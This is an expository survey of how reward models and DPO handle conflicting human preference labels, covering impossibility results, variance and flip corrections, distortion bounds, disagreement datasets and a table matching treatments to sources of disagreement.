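The 70–30 example shows why anonymous labels can't reveal which response has the higher average reward. If everyone favoured A with a gap of 0.10, the votes would also split 52.6 to 47.4, but A would have the higher average reward. Shirali and colleagues prove that without information about annotators, no algorithm can reliably learn the ranking by average reward, whatever continuous rule people use to choose.

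One of their proofs uses a population in which a few people have very strong preferences and everyone else is indifferent. Suppose 99% of users have no preference between A and B, while the remaining 1% are split 70–30 as before but with gaps 100 times as large. B's average reward is still 0.2 higher than A's, and A gets 50.2% of the votes. Making the 1% smaller and their gaps larger in proportion brings the votes as close to 50–50 as one likes, whatever the ranking by average reward.

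The other impossibility result concerns the variance across users of the reward gap between two responses, which a developer could use to correct DPO. Shirali and colleagues show that no M-estimator can learn this variance consistently from anonymous labels. An M-estimator minimizes a total loss over the data, as nearly all practical training methods do. With anonymous labels, that total depends on the population only through the vote shares, and the same vote shares can arise from many different variances.

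### Two labels from the same person

Linking labels in pairs is enough to get past the second result. Let Δ be a user's reward gap, Δ̄ its average across users and V its variance. DPO in effect assumes that the vote share equals σ(Δ̄), where σ is the logistic function. A closer approximation adds a term for the spread:

vote share ≈ σ(Δ̄) + ½σ″(Δ̄)V

Here σ″ is the second derivative, which measures how sharply the curve bends. Shirali and colleagues estimate V and correct DPO in four steps:

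1. Collect labels in pairs, with both labels in a pair coming from the same annotator. The two can concern different prompts.
2. Train a joint likelihood model, J, to predict the probability that one annotator picks the first response in both comparisons.
3. Apply J to the case where both comparisons are the same pair. Let J₁ be the probability of picking the first response both times, and J₂ the probability of picking the first and then the second.
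4. Calculate V = (J₁ − (J₁ + J₂)²) / σ′(Δ̄)², where σ′ is the slope of the curve, and train with DPO using the corrected probability σ(h) + (α/2)σ″(h)V. Here h is the reward gap implied by the model in training, and α sets the strength of the correction.

If the two answers are independent given the person, J₁ is the average of p² and J₂ is the average of p(1 − p). Their sum is E[p], so the numerator is E[p²] − (E[p])², or Var(p). Repeats measure this same variance, and dividing it by the squared slope converts it from the scale of choice probabilities to the scale of rewards.

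If the two answers share a state, they are not independent, which inflates the numerator. In the earlier example that split disagreement into people, states and noise, labels from different sessions give 0.06 and labels from the same session give 0.14. If moods change what people want, a developer who wants to average over moods as well as people might include both, but the result would no longer measure disagreement between people.

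J learns from labels on different pairs and extrapolates to identical ones, so the dataset does not need true repeats. Any dataset with annotator identifiers and several labels per person could be used. But the extrapolation, like the annotator models, will miss a stable taste unrelated to the annotator's other choices.

The correction is also rough when preferences are strong. In the 70–30 example, Var(p) is 0.098 and the formula gives V = 1.60, less than half the true value of 3.36, because the curve is nearly flat at a gap of 3. Even with the true value, the ranking would still be wrong at α = 1, the theoretically recommended strength. The corrected formula, fitted to a 52.6% vote share, puts A ahead by 0.50, which is further from the truth than ordinary DPO. At α = 2, gaps of −0.16 and 1.63 both fit the vote exactly, and training that starts from a gap of zero would move towards −0.16,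 close to the correct −0.2.

This may help explain why Shirali and colleagues got better results with stronger corrections. They tested the method in a small artificial setting with 40 prompts, 40 responses and three types of user. DPO favoured responses that suited the middle type, while the best policy favoured those that suited the other two. The corrected version already favoured the right responses at α = 1, and larger values of α strengthened that preference.

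### Learning from unanimous panels

With more information about annotators, a developer can recover the best single policy exactly. Suppose there are N equally common types and one annotator of each type labels every pair. Shirali and colleagues keep only the pairs on which all N agree. The odds that everyone chose A, as opposed to everyone choosing B, are the product of the individual odds. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, that is e raised to the sum of the reward gaps, so

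P(all chose A, given that all agree) = σ(N × Δ̄)

Running DPO on these pairs, with the model's reward gap multiplied by N, therefore recovers the average reward.

This method can require a very large number of labels. If a panel of ten represents the population in the example, seven members have a gap of 1 and three have a gap of −3. The gaps add up to −2, so B wins 88% of the unanimous votes, and the method correctly prefers B. But only about one panel in 10,000 is unanimous, so the developer would collect about 100,000 labels for each usable comparison.

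Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three user types, no loss that trains the language model directly can both use split panels and find the best policy with enough data. Such a loss must reach its minimum at the average reward gap for every possible combination of choice probabilities. By considering cases where all but two users are nearly certain of their choice, they show that this is possible only if split panels add the same amount to the loss whatever the model does, so the model learns nothing from them.

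The theorem doesn't apply to methods that train separate reward models. A developer can train one for each type of annotator, average their rewards, relabel the dataset using the averaged reward and then run DPO. This uses every label, but it takes more training and storage and requires knowing each annotator's type. If people of the same type disagree, the error in the 70–30 example recurs within that type.

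The unanimous-panel method also depends on people being inconsistent, because it estimates how strong a preference is from how often a person goes against it. In world B, each person always makes the same choice, so a panel with members from both camps would never agree.

Shirali and colleagues tested the unanimous-sample loss by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on prompts and responses from the HH dataset, with about 161,000 pairs for training and 17,000 for testing. They replaced the human labels with those of three simulated types of user, who preferred long, short and medium-length texts. Accuracy here means agreement with the average reward of the three types:

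| Trained model | One label from a random type | Unanimous labels |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 89.6% | 93.9% |
| DPO | 67.4% | 71.7% |

Accuracy rose in all five runs of each comparison, by 1 to 9 points for DPO. However, the simulation drew new labels from the three types until they agreed, so every pair ended up with a usable label. This took at least three labels per pair, and an average of 12 where all three types were indifferent, while the ordinary dataset used one label per pair. The test therefore doesn't show which method is better for the same number of labels. Real annotators might also refuse to change their answers, however often a developer asked.

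### How much average utility a model can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how large the loss can be. They give each user a utility between 0 and 1 for every response, and assume users choose A over B with probability σ(c(u(A) − u(B))), where a larger c means more consistent choices. A method's distortion is the best possible average utility divided by the average utility that the trained model achieves, for the population that makes this ratio largest.

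The 70–30 example fits this model with c = 3. The minority gives B a utility of 1 and A a utility of 0, while the majority gives A ⅓ and B 0. The average utility is 0.30 for B and 0.23 for A, so a model that chooses A has a distortion of 1.29.

If each user provides one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(c/2) × (1 + e^−c) / (1 − e^−c)

when there are many possible responses. The proof uses a minority that loves one response and a majority that slightly prefers all the others, in proportions that make every vote 50–50. The votes then give no clue as to which response the minority loves.

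Nash learning from human feedback, or NLHF, achieves this bound. It doesn't assign rewards, and instead looks for a mix of responses that no other mix would beat in a vote. For RLHF and DPO without a penalty for drifting from the original model, Gölz and colleagues prove an upper limit equal to the square of the bound:

| Consistency (c) | Choices that match the strongest possible preference | Best possible guarantee (NLHF) | Upper limit for RLHF and DPO |
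|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 3 | 95% | 1.66 | 2.75 |
| 5 | 99% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The guarantees get worse as annotators become more consistent. If someone always picks the response they like better, their choices show which response they prefer but not how strongly they prefer it. A developer who screens out inconsistent annotators could therefore remove information about strength of preference along with careless mistakes.

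NLHF's advantage is only in the worst case. With two responses, it picks the winner of the vote, so it would also choose A in the 70–30 example. But when developers penalize drift from the original model, as they usually do, the distortion of RLHF and DPO can grow exponentially with c, while NLHF keeps the same guarantee. This can happen when most labels compare responses with a popular one that the original model almost never writes. Training ranks the other responses by how they do against the popular one, which can be misleading. The penalty then keeps the model from writing the popular response, so its output depends on the misleading ranking of the others.

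Gölz and colleagues note that asking the same user about each pair many times would reveal that user's utilities and remove the distortion. This again requires the user's answers to vary independently. Their model allows a user's answers to the same pair to be perfectly correlated, and in that case repeats add no information.

A model that has information about its users can also give different users different answers. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) extend NLHF so that the same guarantee holds within every group the developer names in advance, even if the groups overlap. In a test using people's ratings of four coffees and one simulated comparison per person, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under ordinary NLHF.

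### Ways around the missing strength of preference

Aouad and colleagues avoid the impossibility result by assuming that users' utilities are spread symmetrically around their average. Under this assumption, the response most users prefer also has the higher average reward. Their sign estimator therefore ignores the size of each majority and looks for a reward function that agrees with as many labels as possible. In practice, the developer replaces the usual training loss with a smooth approximation of the number of wrong predictions, which requires no annotator identifiers.

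The sign estimator was tested on 200 "digital twins", which are language-model imitations of real people based on about 500 survey answers each. GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each twin was to prefer one response to another, for about 44,000 pairs. Ordinary training ranked 12% of pairs differently from the twins' average utility, compared with 8% for the sign estimator. The sign estimator also reduced the angle between the estimated and true average tastes from 63° to 41°, which is still a large error. It beat a method that sorts users into groups, even though that method had data on which labels came from the same user.

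The twins didn't satisfy the symmetry assumption, so the method seems to work even when the assumption doesn't hold exactly. But the experiment treats GPT-4o-mini's probabilities as a person's inconsistency, and they may reflect the model's own uncertainty about what that person would choose. The version at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, also called *The Sign Estimator*, adds tests on real human feedback and again reports more accurate predictions than the standard method.

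The 70–30 example badly violates the symmetry assumption, since 70% of users are 1.2 above the average gap and 30% are 2.8 below it. The sign estimator would choose A, as DPO does. It corrects errors that come from combining many pairs in training, but it can't detect a minority with strong preferences on a single pair.

Developers can also record how long each choice takes. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) models a choice as evidence that builds up faster when the preference is stronger. Under that model, anonymous choices and response times together give a consistent estimate of the average preference. Annotators also take longer when they read slowly or the responses are long, so a developer would have to separate reading time from deciding time.

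### Is average reward the right goal?

Shirali and colleagues argue for averaging mainly because choices don't reveal the absolute level of anyone's rewards. Adding 10 to both of a user's rewards changes none of that user's choices, but it can change the outcome of a rule such as "choose the response whose least satisfied user has the highest reward". In the 70–30 example, adding 10 to the majority's rewards makes that rule choose B, and adding 10 to the minority's makes it choose A. They prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums of users' rewards avoid this problem, and they consider equal weights the natural choice. Helping the worst-off may still be the right goal, but a developer would need data other than comparisons to pursue it.

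Averaging also assumes that different people's rewards are on the same scale, but choices can't show whether a preference is weak or the annotator is noisy. If the majority in the example had a gap of 3 and were three times as noisy, they would make the same choices, but the average reward would be 1.2 higher for A. In world B, where everyone is perfectly consistent, every reward gap would be infinite and the average would have no meaning.

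People also disagree about whether strong preferences should count for more. Siththaranjan and colleagues show the harm of ignoring them in their Pell Grant example, but warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes Borda count as choosing a compromise to which no group strongly objects, a tendency that Shirali and colleagues call "mediocrity promotion". But under Borda count the majority can still outvote a minority that objects strongly, as it does in the 70–30 example.

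How to combine conflicting labels depends partly on why the developer asks annotators for them. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) says annotators may extend the designers' own judgement, provide evidence about some fact, or have authority to decide as representatives of the public. If they are extending the designers' judgement, a label that the designers would reject is a mistake, however consistently the annotator gives it. If they are providing evidence, it makes sense to give more weight to reliable annotators. If they have authority, there is a case for giving everyone an equal vote, including people who care little or change their minds.

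The choice matters more for some decisions than for others. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) compares preferences in four datasets. In the two about kidney allocation and food rescue, people mostly agree on which features are good but differ in how much they care about each one. In the other two, Community Alignment and Moral Machine, many people want opposite things.

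Shirali and colleagues accept that the choice is social and political, and that a policymaker might give more weight to disadvantaged people. They also acknowledge that some preferences may not correspond to any reward, in which case a developer would have to define the goal using choice probabilities. For example, the developer could minimize the number of people who would almost never choose the response. Repeating comparisons in separate sessions provides evidence about those probabilities without assuming anything about how strongly people feel.

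## Reward models trained on mistaken and disputed labels

A developer who trains a reward model on conflicting labels has to decide how to handle the conflicts, even without repeated labels from the same rater to show what caused them. One approach is to assume that people share a preference and that some labels are mistakes, then correct for those mistakes in training. Another is to assume that most conflicts reflect real differences between people, then train the reward model to represent those differences.

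### Labels that flip

In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) treat conflicting labels as a sign of mistakes. They describe labelling in two stages. An annotator first chooses according to their true intention, which follows the Bradley–Terry model. An external factor, such as distraction or data tampering, then reverses some of the labels. Their method, flipping-aware DPO (FA-DPO), tries to recover the original choices.

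Let c be the model's probability that the true choice matches the recorded label, and let ε be the probability of a flip. A recorded label is either a matching choice that didn't flip or an opposite choice that did, so its probability is

(1 − ε)c + ε(1 − c)

The FA-DPO loss is the average negative log of this expression over the dataset. As in DPO, c comes from the reward gap implied by the language model. If ε is zero, the loss equals DPO's.

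Earlier noise-robust losses use one flip rate for the whole dataset. For example, robust DPO, or rDPO, combines the ordinary loss L for the recorded label with the loss L′ for the opposite label, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out:

((1 − ε)L − εL′) / (1 − 2ε)

The subtraction cancels the average effect of the flips. The guide suggests that rates of 5% to 20% cover most real annotation noise.

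In FA-DPO, ε varies between pairs. A logistic regression predicts it from the responses' lengths, their probabilities under the language model, and their implied rewards. For each of these features, the regression uses the average across the two responses and the absolute difference between them. It includes no information about the annotator, so everyone who labels a pair is assigned the same chance of a flip.

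Training begins with a warm-up that fits the flip model, then alternates between the flip model and the language model. The idea is that neural networks learn general patterns before they memorize noisy labels, so early predictions can help identify which labels are wrong.

The losses differ in how strongly each label pulls on the language model. The table gives this weight for a flip rate of 30%, and includes cDPO, another loss with a fixed rate:

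| Loss | Weight of a label | Model undecided (c = 0.5) | Model confident the label is wrong (c = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1 − c | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| cDPO | 1 − c − ε | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| rDPO | 1 − c + ε/(1 − 2ε) | 1.25 | 1.70 |
| FA-DPO | (1 − c) × (1 − 2ε)c / ((1 − 2ε)c + ε) | 0.20 | 0.06 |

Under FA-DPO, a label that contradicts a confident model has almost no effect. This helps if the label is a mistake. But if it comes from a minority with different tastes, that minority's labels will have less and less effect as the model learns what the majority likes. If ε is above 0.5, the weight is negative, and training favours the response the annotator rejected.

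### What the guarantees assume

Xu, Ye and colleagues prove that minimizing the FA-DPO loss on flipped data gives the same model as minimizing the DPO loss on clean data, provided the flip probabilities are correct and none of them equals 0.5. The proof relies on flipping being reversible. Flipping turns c into ε + (1 − 2ε)c, so subtracting ε and dividing by 1 − 2ε recovers c. This fails when ε is 0.5, because 1 − 2ε is then zero and the recorded label is a coin toss whatever the annotator intended.

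A second theorem shows that training finds the correct flip model quickly if the language model's preferences are already correct. The consistency theorem instead assumes that the flip rates are known, so neither theorem shows that a dataset can determine both the preferences and the flip rates.

Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2023), in *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning*, explain that one label per item isn't enough to separate the clean label distribution from the error rate, because many combinations of the two produce the same noisy labels. They show that a choice between two responses needs at least three noisy labels per item, just as a binomial mixture of two groups does.

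The three labels must all be noisy versions of one clean label. Labels from the same annotator meet this condition if the annotator's preference is stable, but labels from different people meet it only if those people agree, which is what the developer is trying to find out. To avoid collecting more labels, Nguyen and colleagues use labels from similar items, but this doesn't help separate errors from tastes that people apply to all such items.

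### Tests with artificial flips

To test FA-DPO, Xu, Ye and colleagues mostly added flips to existing data. They used UltraFeedback, whose labels come from an AI model, and HH_Golden, a version of Anthropic's HH data in which the chosen and rejected responses are easier to tell apart. A logistic model gave each pair a flip probability based on its features, and they reversed the label if that probability reached 0.8. The table shows how often the trained models preferred the correct response on test data without added flips:

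| Language model and data | Labels flipped | DPO | Best other method | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, UltraFeedback | 0% | 68.2% | 70.8% | 73.1% |
| Pythia-1B, UltraFeedback | 40% | 51.9% | 54.1% | 70.8% |
| Pythia-1B, HH_Golden | 40% | 58.6% | 62.0% | 98.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, UltraFeedback | 40% | 65.0% | 66.6% | 78.9% |
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 40% | 62.1% | 64.4% | 78.5% |

The gains are large, but the simulation favors the method. The artificial flips follow a fixed rule, so once FA-DPO has learned which pairs they affect, it can reverse those labels and lose very little information. This would explain why its accuracy on UltraFeedback was higher with 40% of labels flipped than with 10% (67.2%). Lapses by real annotators would be much harder to predict from the text.

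Without added label flips, FA-DPO was 2.3 points more accurate than the next-best method on UltraFeedback. But when an AI judge compared each trained model's answers with the starting model's, FA-DPO won 66.9% of the time and DPO won 67.0%. None of the experiments used repeated labels from people.

Other methods also assume that a clean set of preferences underlies the data. In *RE-PO*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) attribute label noise to annotator errors, inconsistent instructions, varying expertise and careless or hostile feedback. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback Through Provably Robust Model Alignment* introduces Hölder-DPO, which estimates which labels are wrong and how many, and applies it to the HH dataset. HH doesn't identify who gave each label, so some of the "mislabels" the method finds could be minority preferences.

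*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) takes a position in between. It counts disagreement as valid only if both annotators prefer the same response and differ about how much better it is, as when one rates two responses "good" and "normal" and the other rates them "good" and "bad". It would therefore not count the two opposite votes on the blue cocktail recipes as valid disagreement.

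### Ten sources of disagreement

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Diverging Preferences* that most conflicts between annotators are not mistakes. They released the individual labels for two datasets previously published with only combined labels. MultiPref has about 10,000 response pairs, each labelled by four annotators. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five annotators scored both responses in each pair from 1 to 5. Preferences "diverge" if annotators favour different responses, unless all of them reported ties or slight preferences. Preferences diverged for 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

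Zhang, Wang and colleagues studied 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and sorted the causes into ten categories in four classes. A pair can have several causes, so the shares add up to more than 100%:

| Class | Category | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Prompt open to several interpretations | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
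| Style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Invented facts or broken output | 14% | 24% |

They conclude that individual preferences cause most disagreements. When three of them classified another 50 pairs from each dataset, their agreement was moderate, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58.

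The categories describe how two responses differ, which may not be why the annotators chose differently. If one response is long and the other short, two annotators may disagree because they have lasting, opposite preferences about length, or because both are nearly indifferent and chose by chance. Zhang, Wang and colleagues didn't have annotators label the pairs again, so they can't tell which explanation is right.

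The "errors" class covers mistakes in the responses, which some annotators miss or take less seriously than others. It doesn't cover misclicks, which nobody could find by reading the pair. The figure of less than 25% that Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank cite for annotation error is therefore not an upper limit on noise.

Some conflicting labels in MultiPref may reflect differences in expertise, since each pair has two labels from crowdworkers and two from screened experts. *Whose Gold?* (2026) finds that the two groups disagree substantially on individual pairs but rank the dataset's six language models in the same order. These disagreements can cancel out in a short ranking, but they can still affect a reward model because it learns from the individual pairs.

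### How reward models score disputed pairs

Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry reward models on MultiPref in two ways, using either the majority's choice for each pair or every annotator's label as a separate example. This is the average probability that each model gave to the response it scored higher:

| Test pairs | Trained on majority choices | Trained on all labels |
|---|---|---|
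| Annotators agree on a preference | 79% | 67% |
| Most annotators report a tie | 66% | 58% |
| Preferences diverge | 80% | 66% |
| Annotators strongly prefer different responses | 82% | 69% |

Training on all the labels made the model less confident about every kind of pair, but it still didn't distinguish disputed pairs from agreed ones. A Bradley–Terry model can match the vote share on a pair when it is trained on many labels for that pair, but here it had to predict the share for new pairs from their text.

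Like Siththaranjan and colleagues, Zhang, Wang and colleagues give each response a normal distribution of rewards, but they let the rewards of the two responses in a pair be correlated. In training, the correlation is larger when more annotators call the pair a tie. Reward differences of less than 0.5 count as ties, those from 0.5 to 1.5 as slight preferences, and larger ones as significant preferences. Training brings the predicted share of each answer as close as possible to the share of annotators who gave it. For HelpSteer2, a second model predicts how many annotators will give a response each score from 1 to 5, and treats the response as divisive if scores of 1 and 5 are both likely.

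In the results below, "detection" is the chance that the model ranks a random disputed pair as more disputed than a random agreed one, so 0.5 is guessing:

| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref detection | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority choices | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Siththaranjan and colleagues' version | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
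| Mean and spread | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Shares of scores from 1 to 5 | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The new mean-and-spread model is as accurate as Bradley–Terry and detects some disputes, but it ranks nearly four in ten MultiPref comparisons incorrectly. The spread also combines every source of variation, because no annotator judged the same pair twice.

*Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) uses more flexible distributions and reports that these distributions have several peaks more often when people disagree more. One cluster of very low scores and another of very high scores makes a firm split between raters more plausible, but only repeated ratings from the same people could show whether they would stay in their clusters.

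AI judges, which developers use to evaluate chatbots, also tend to choose a winner when people disagree. The judge that Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested chose a winner for 73.8% of the MultiPref pairs on which people's preferences diverged, compared with 73.1% of pairs on which people agreed. A chatbot that follows a reasonable minority view can therefore lose points for it.

### One 70–30 split, two readings

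Suppose 70 of 100 annotators choose response A, the other 30 choose B, and the developer knows nothing else. A plain Bradley–Terry model gives A a reward advantage of log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. If the developer assumes a flip rate ε, the corrected share for A must satisfy ε + (1 − 2ε)c = 0.7:

| Assumed flip rate | Corrected share for A | Reward gap in favour of A |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 0.85 |
| 10% | 75% | 1.10 |
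| 20% | 83% | 1.61 |
| 30% | 100% | Infinite |

All four rows fit the votes perfectly. With a flip rate of 30%, the preference for A becomes unanimous and the 30 votes for B are all mistakes. Whether that is right depends on how the votes came about:

| What lies behind the votes | 30% flip correction | Plain Bradley–Terry | Chance that a person contradicts themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone prefers A, but random slips reverse 30% of labels | Right | Gap too small, though A still comes first | 42% |
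| Everyone leans towards A and chooses it 70% of the time | Wrong: makes a mild preference certain | Right | 42% |
| 70% always prefer A and 30% always prefer B | Wrong: erases the minority | Right about the vote, wrong about every person | 0% |

The plain model doesn't protect the minority either. After full DPO training, the odds of writing A instead of B are the original model's odds multiplied by e^(gap/β). If the original model wrote both equally often, a gap of 0.85 and a β of 0.1 would make A about 4,800 times as likely as B, and the chatbot's answers would match the proportions of the votes only if β were 1.

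On real data, a flip model could easily misclassify disagreement as labeling error. Verbosity is the most common source of disagreement in both of Zhang, Wang and colleagues' datasets, and FA-DPO uses the difference in length to predict flips. If a minority prefers short answers, labels will conflict most when the lengths differ most. The flip model can then treat the minority's preference as errors caused by long answers.

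Repeating comparisons in different sessions would identify the firm split, but it wouldn't distinguish random slips from a mild preference, because annotators contradict themselves 42% of the time in both cases. To tell these two cases apart, the developer could show annotators their choices and ask whether they stand by them.

### A second look at one's own labels

In *VariErr NLI*, four annotators labeled pairs of sentences and explained each label in one sentence. In a second round, they judged everyone's explanations, including their own, without seeing who had written them. A label on an item counted as an error if nobody who had given it still accepted their own explanation.

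In one item, a newspaper insert might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents. An annotator took this to support a price of up to $5, apparently confusing cents with dollars, and rejected that explanation in the second round. Overall, annotators stood by 89% of their explanations. Removing the errors they recognized reduced the average number of different labels per item from 1.76 to 1.50, so about two thirds of the variation beyond a single label remained.

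Annotators who reject their own label after reading other people's explanations may have been persuaded by a better argument, so the label wasn't necessarily a slip. In the 70–30 example, annotators who clicked B by mistake would probably withdraw their choice, while those who prefer B would defend it. Annotators with only a mild preference might accept either answer.

The dataset also provides a test of automatic error detection. Each method ranked 878 item-label pairs, about 15% of which were errors, by how likely the label was to be wrong. The top 100 labels included 18 to 24 errors when ranked by methods that track how a model learns each label during training, 46 when ranked by GPT-4, and 47 when ranked by how many other annotators accepted the explanations.

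The weak results of the training-based methods are a reason for caution about FA-DPO, whose warm-up relies on a similar idea. The comparison with GPT-4 is not entirely fair, however, because only GPT-4 had access to the explanations.

*Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) looks for lasting habits in the same data. It finds that the annotators differ in how often they use each label and that pairwise agreement is moderate (kappas of 0.31 to 0.41). Habits that hold across many items are less likely to be slips, but they could reflect different judgement or different readings of the task.

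### The item, the person or the format

How a developer asks the question can also change the answer. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 graduate students judge pairs of possible replies to 720 conversations from Anthropic's HH dataset. In one format, students rated each reply separately from 1 to 5. In the other, they compared the two replies and chose A, B or neither. The same two students judged each item in both formats, at different times. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined.

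| Comparison | Same answer | Opposite preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Two people, separate ratings | 54% | 14% |
| Two people, direct choice | 59% | 19% |
| One person, rating compared with choice | 60% | 12% |

In the remaining cases, one answer was a tie and the other wasn't. One person's answers in the two formats matched about as often as two people's answers in the same format. Dsouza and Kovatchev suggest that the formats measure different things. But nobody repeated an item in the same format, so the 40% of answers that changed include ordinary inconsistency. In the three-day retest of chatbot answers, 32% of choices changed even though the format stayed the same.

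They also tested whether the same items were ambiguous in both formats, counting an item as ambiguous if the two students' scores were at least three points apart. About 10% of ratings and 13% of direct comparisons met this threshold, but the two sets overlapped by only 25%. They conclude that ambiguity depends more on task design than on the item.

Two annotators per item are too few to establish that. Suppose 40% of items are ambiguous, and each of these has an independent one in four chance of producing a large conflict in each format. Each format would then flag 10% of all items, and only 25% of the items flagged in one format would also be flagged in the other, even though the format had no effect.

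The same two people judged each item in both formats, so a firm disagreement between them should have appeared both times. Most large conflicts appeared in only one format, which suggests that they came from chance or from something specific to that format.

When language models with up to 8 billion parameters replaced the students, they agreed with each other more than the students had, with kappas of at least 0.75 compared with 0.43 to 0.48. But the items the models disagreed on had less than 7% overlap with those people disagreed on, so a developer can't use disagreement between such models to find the pairs that people dispute.

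### Choosing a treatment

Denoising, personalizing or querying addresses some of these causes, but rater states and differing readings need other treatments. Researchers have proposed treatments for all of the causes, though few have used real repeat labels to test whether the treatment fits the cause.

To handle momentary noise, a developer can collect labels from more people or let the noise level vary. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* learns a noise level for each prompt and also uses the strength of each preference. Its model won 65% to 68% of length-corrected comparisons with DPO on HelpSteer3 prompts, as scored by a reward model. The gain can't be attributed to the noise level alone. The learned level may also reflect an unclear task or errors in the model.

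Hidden ties are common enough to matter. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) finds that Chatbot Arena voters declare a tie in 11.4% of votes for the median pair of chatbots, and in 21.1% when the chatbots are closely matched. Dropping these votes tends to make close chatbots look further apart than they are, so a developer should let raters declare ties and include those ties in the analysis.

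| Diagnosis | Evidence for it | Treatment | Tested on real repeated labels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentary noise | People contradict themselves within a session, even with a tie option | Average over more people; correct for flips only if people disown those labels | Partly. The *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* team dropped slight preferences after a small retest. *VariErr NLI* used a second look, on a different task. FA-DPO's tests used artificial flips. |
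| Shifted state | People agree with themselves less across sessions than within one | Spread labels over several sessions; let the chatbot respond to the user's situation | No, only argued for |
| Stable disagreement | People agree with themselves weeks later but not with each other | Separate rewards for different people or groups; for a single model, predict the spread or use a variance-corrected DPO loss | No. Zhang, Wang and colleagues used real labels without repeats, and Shirali and colleagues simulated users for the corrected loss. |
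| Differing readings of the criteria | The conflict looks stable but shrinks when the instructions become clearer | Rewrite the criteria or ask narrower questions, then collect new labels | No, only argued for, by Ghafouri and colleagues among others |
| Hidden ties | People choose a tie when they can, and may otherwise answer at random | Offer a tie option and don't train the model to favour either response | No. Saravanan and colleagues simulated both the repeats and the ties. |
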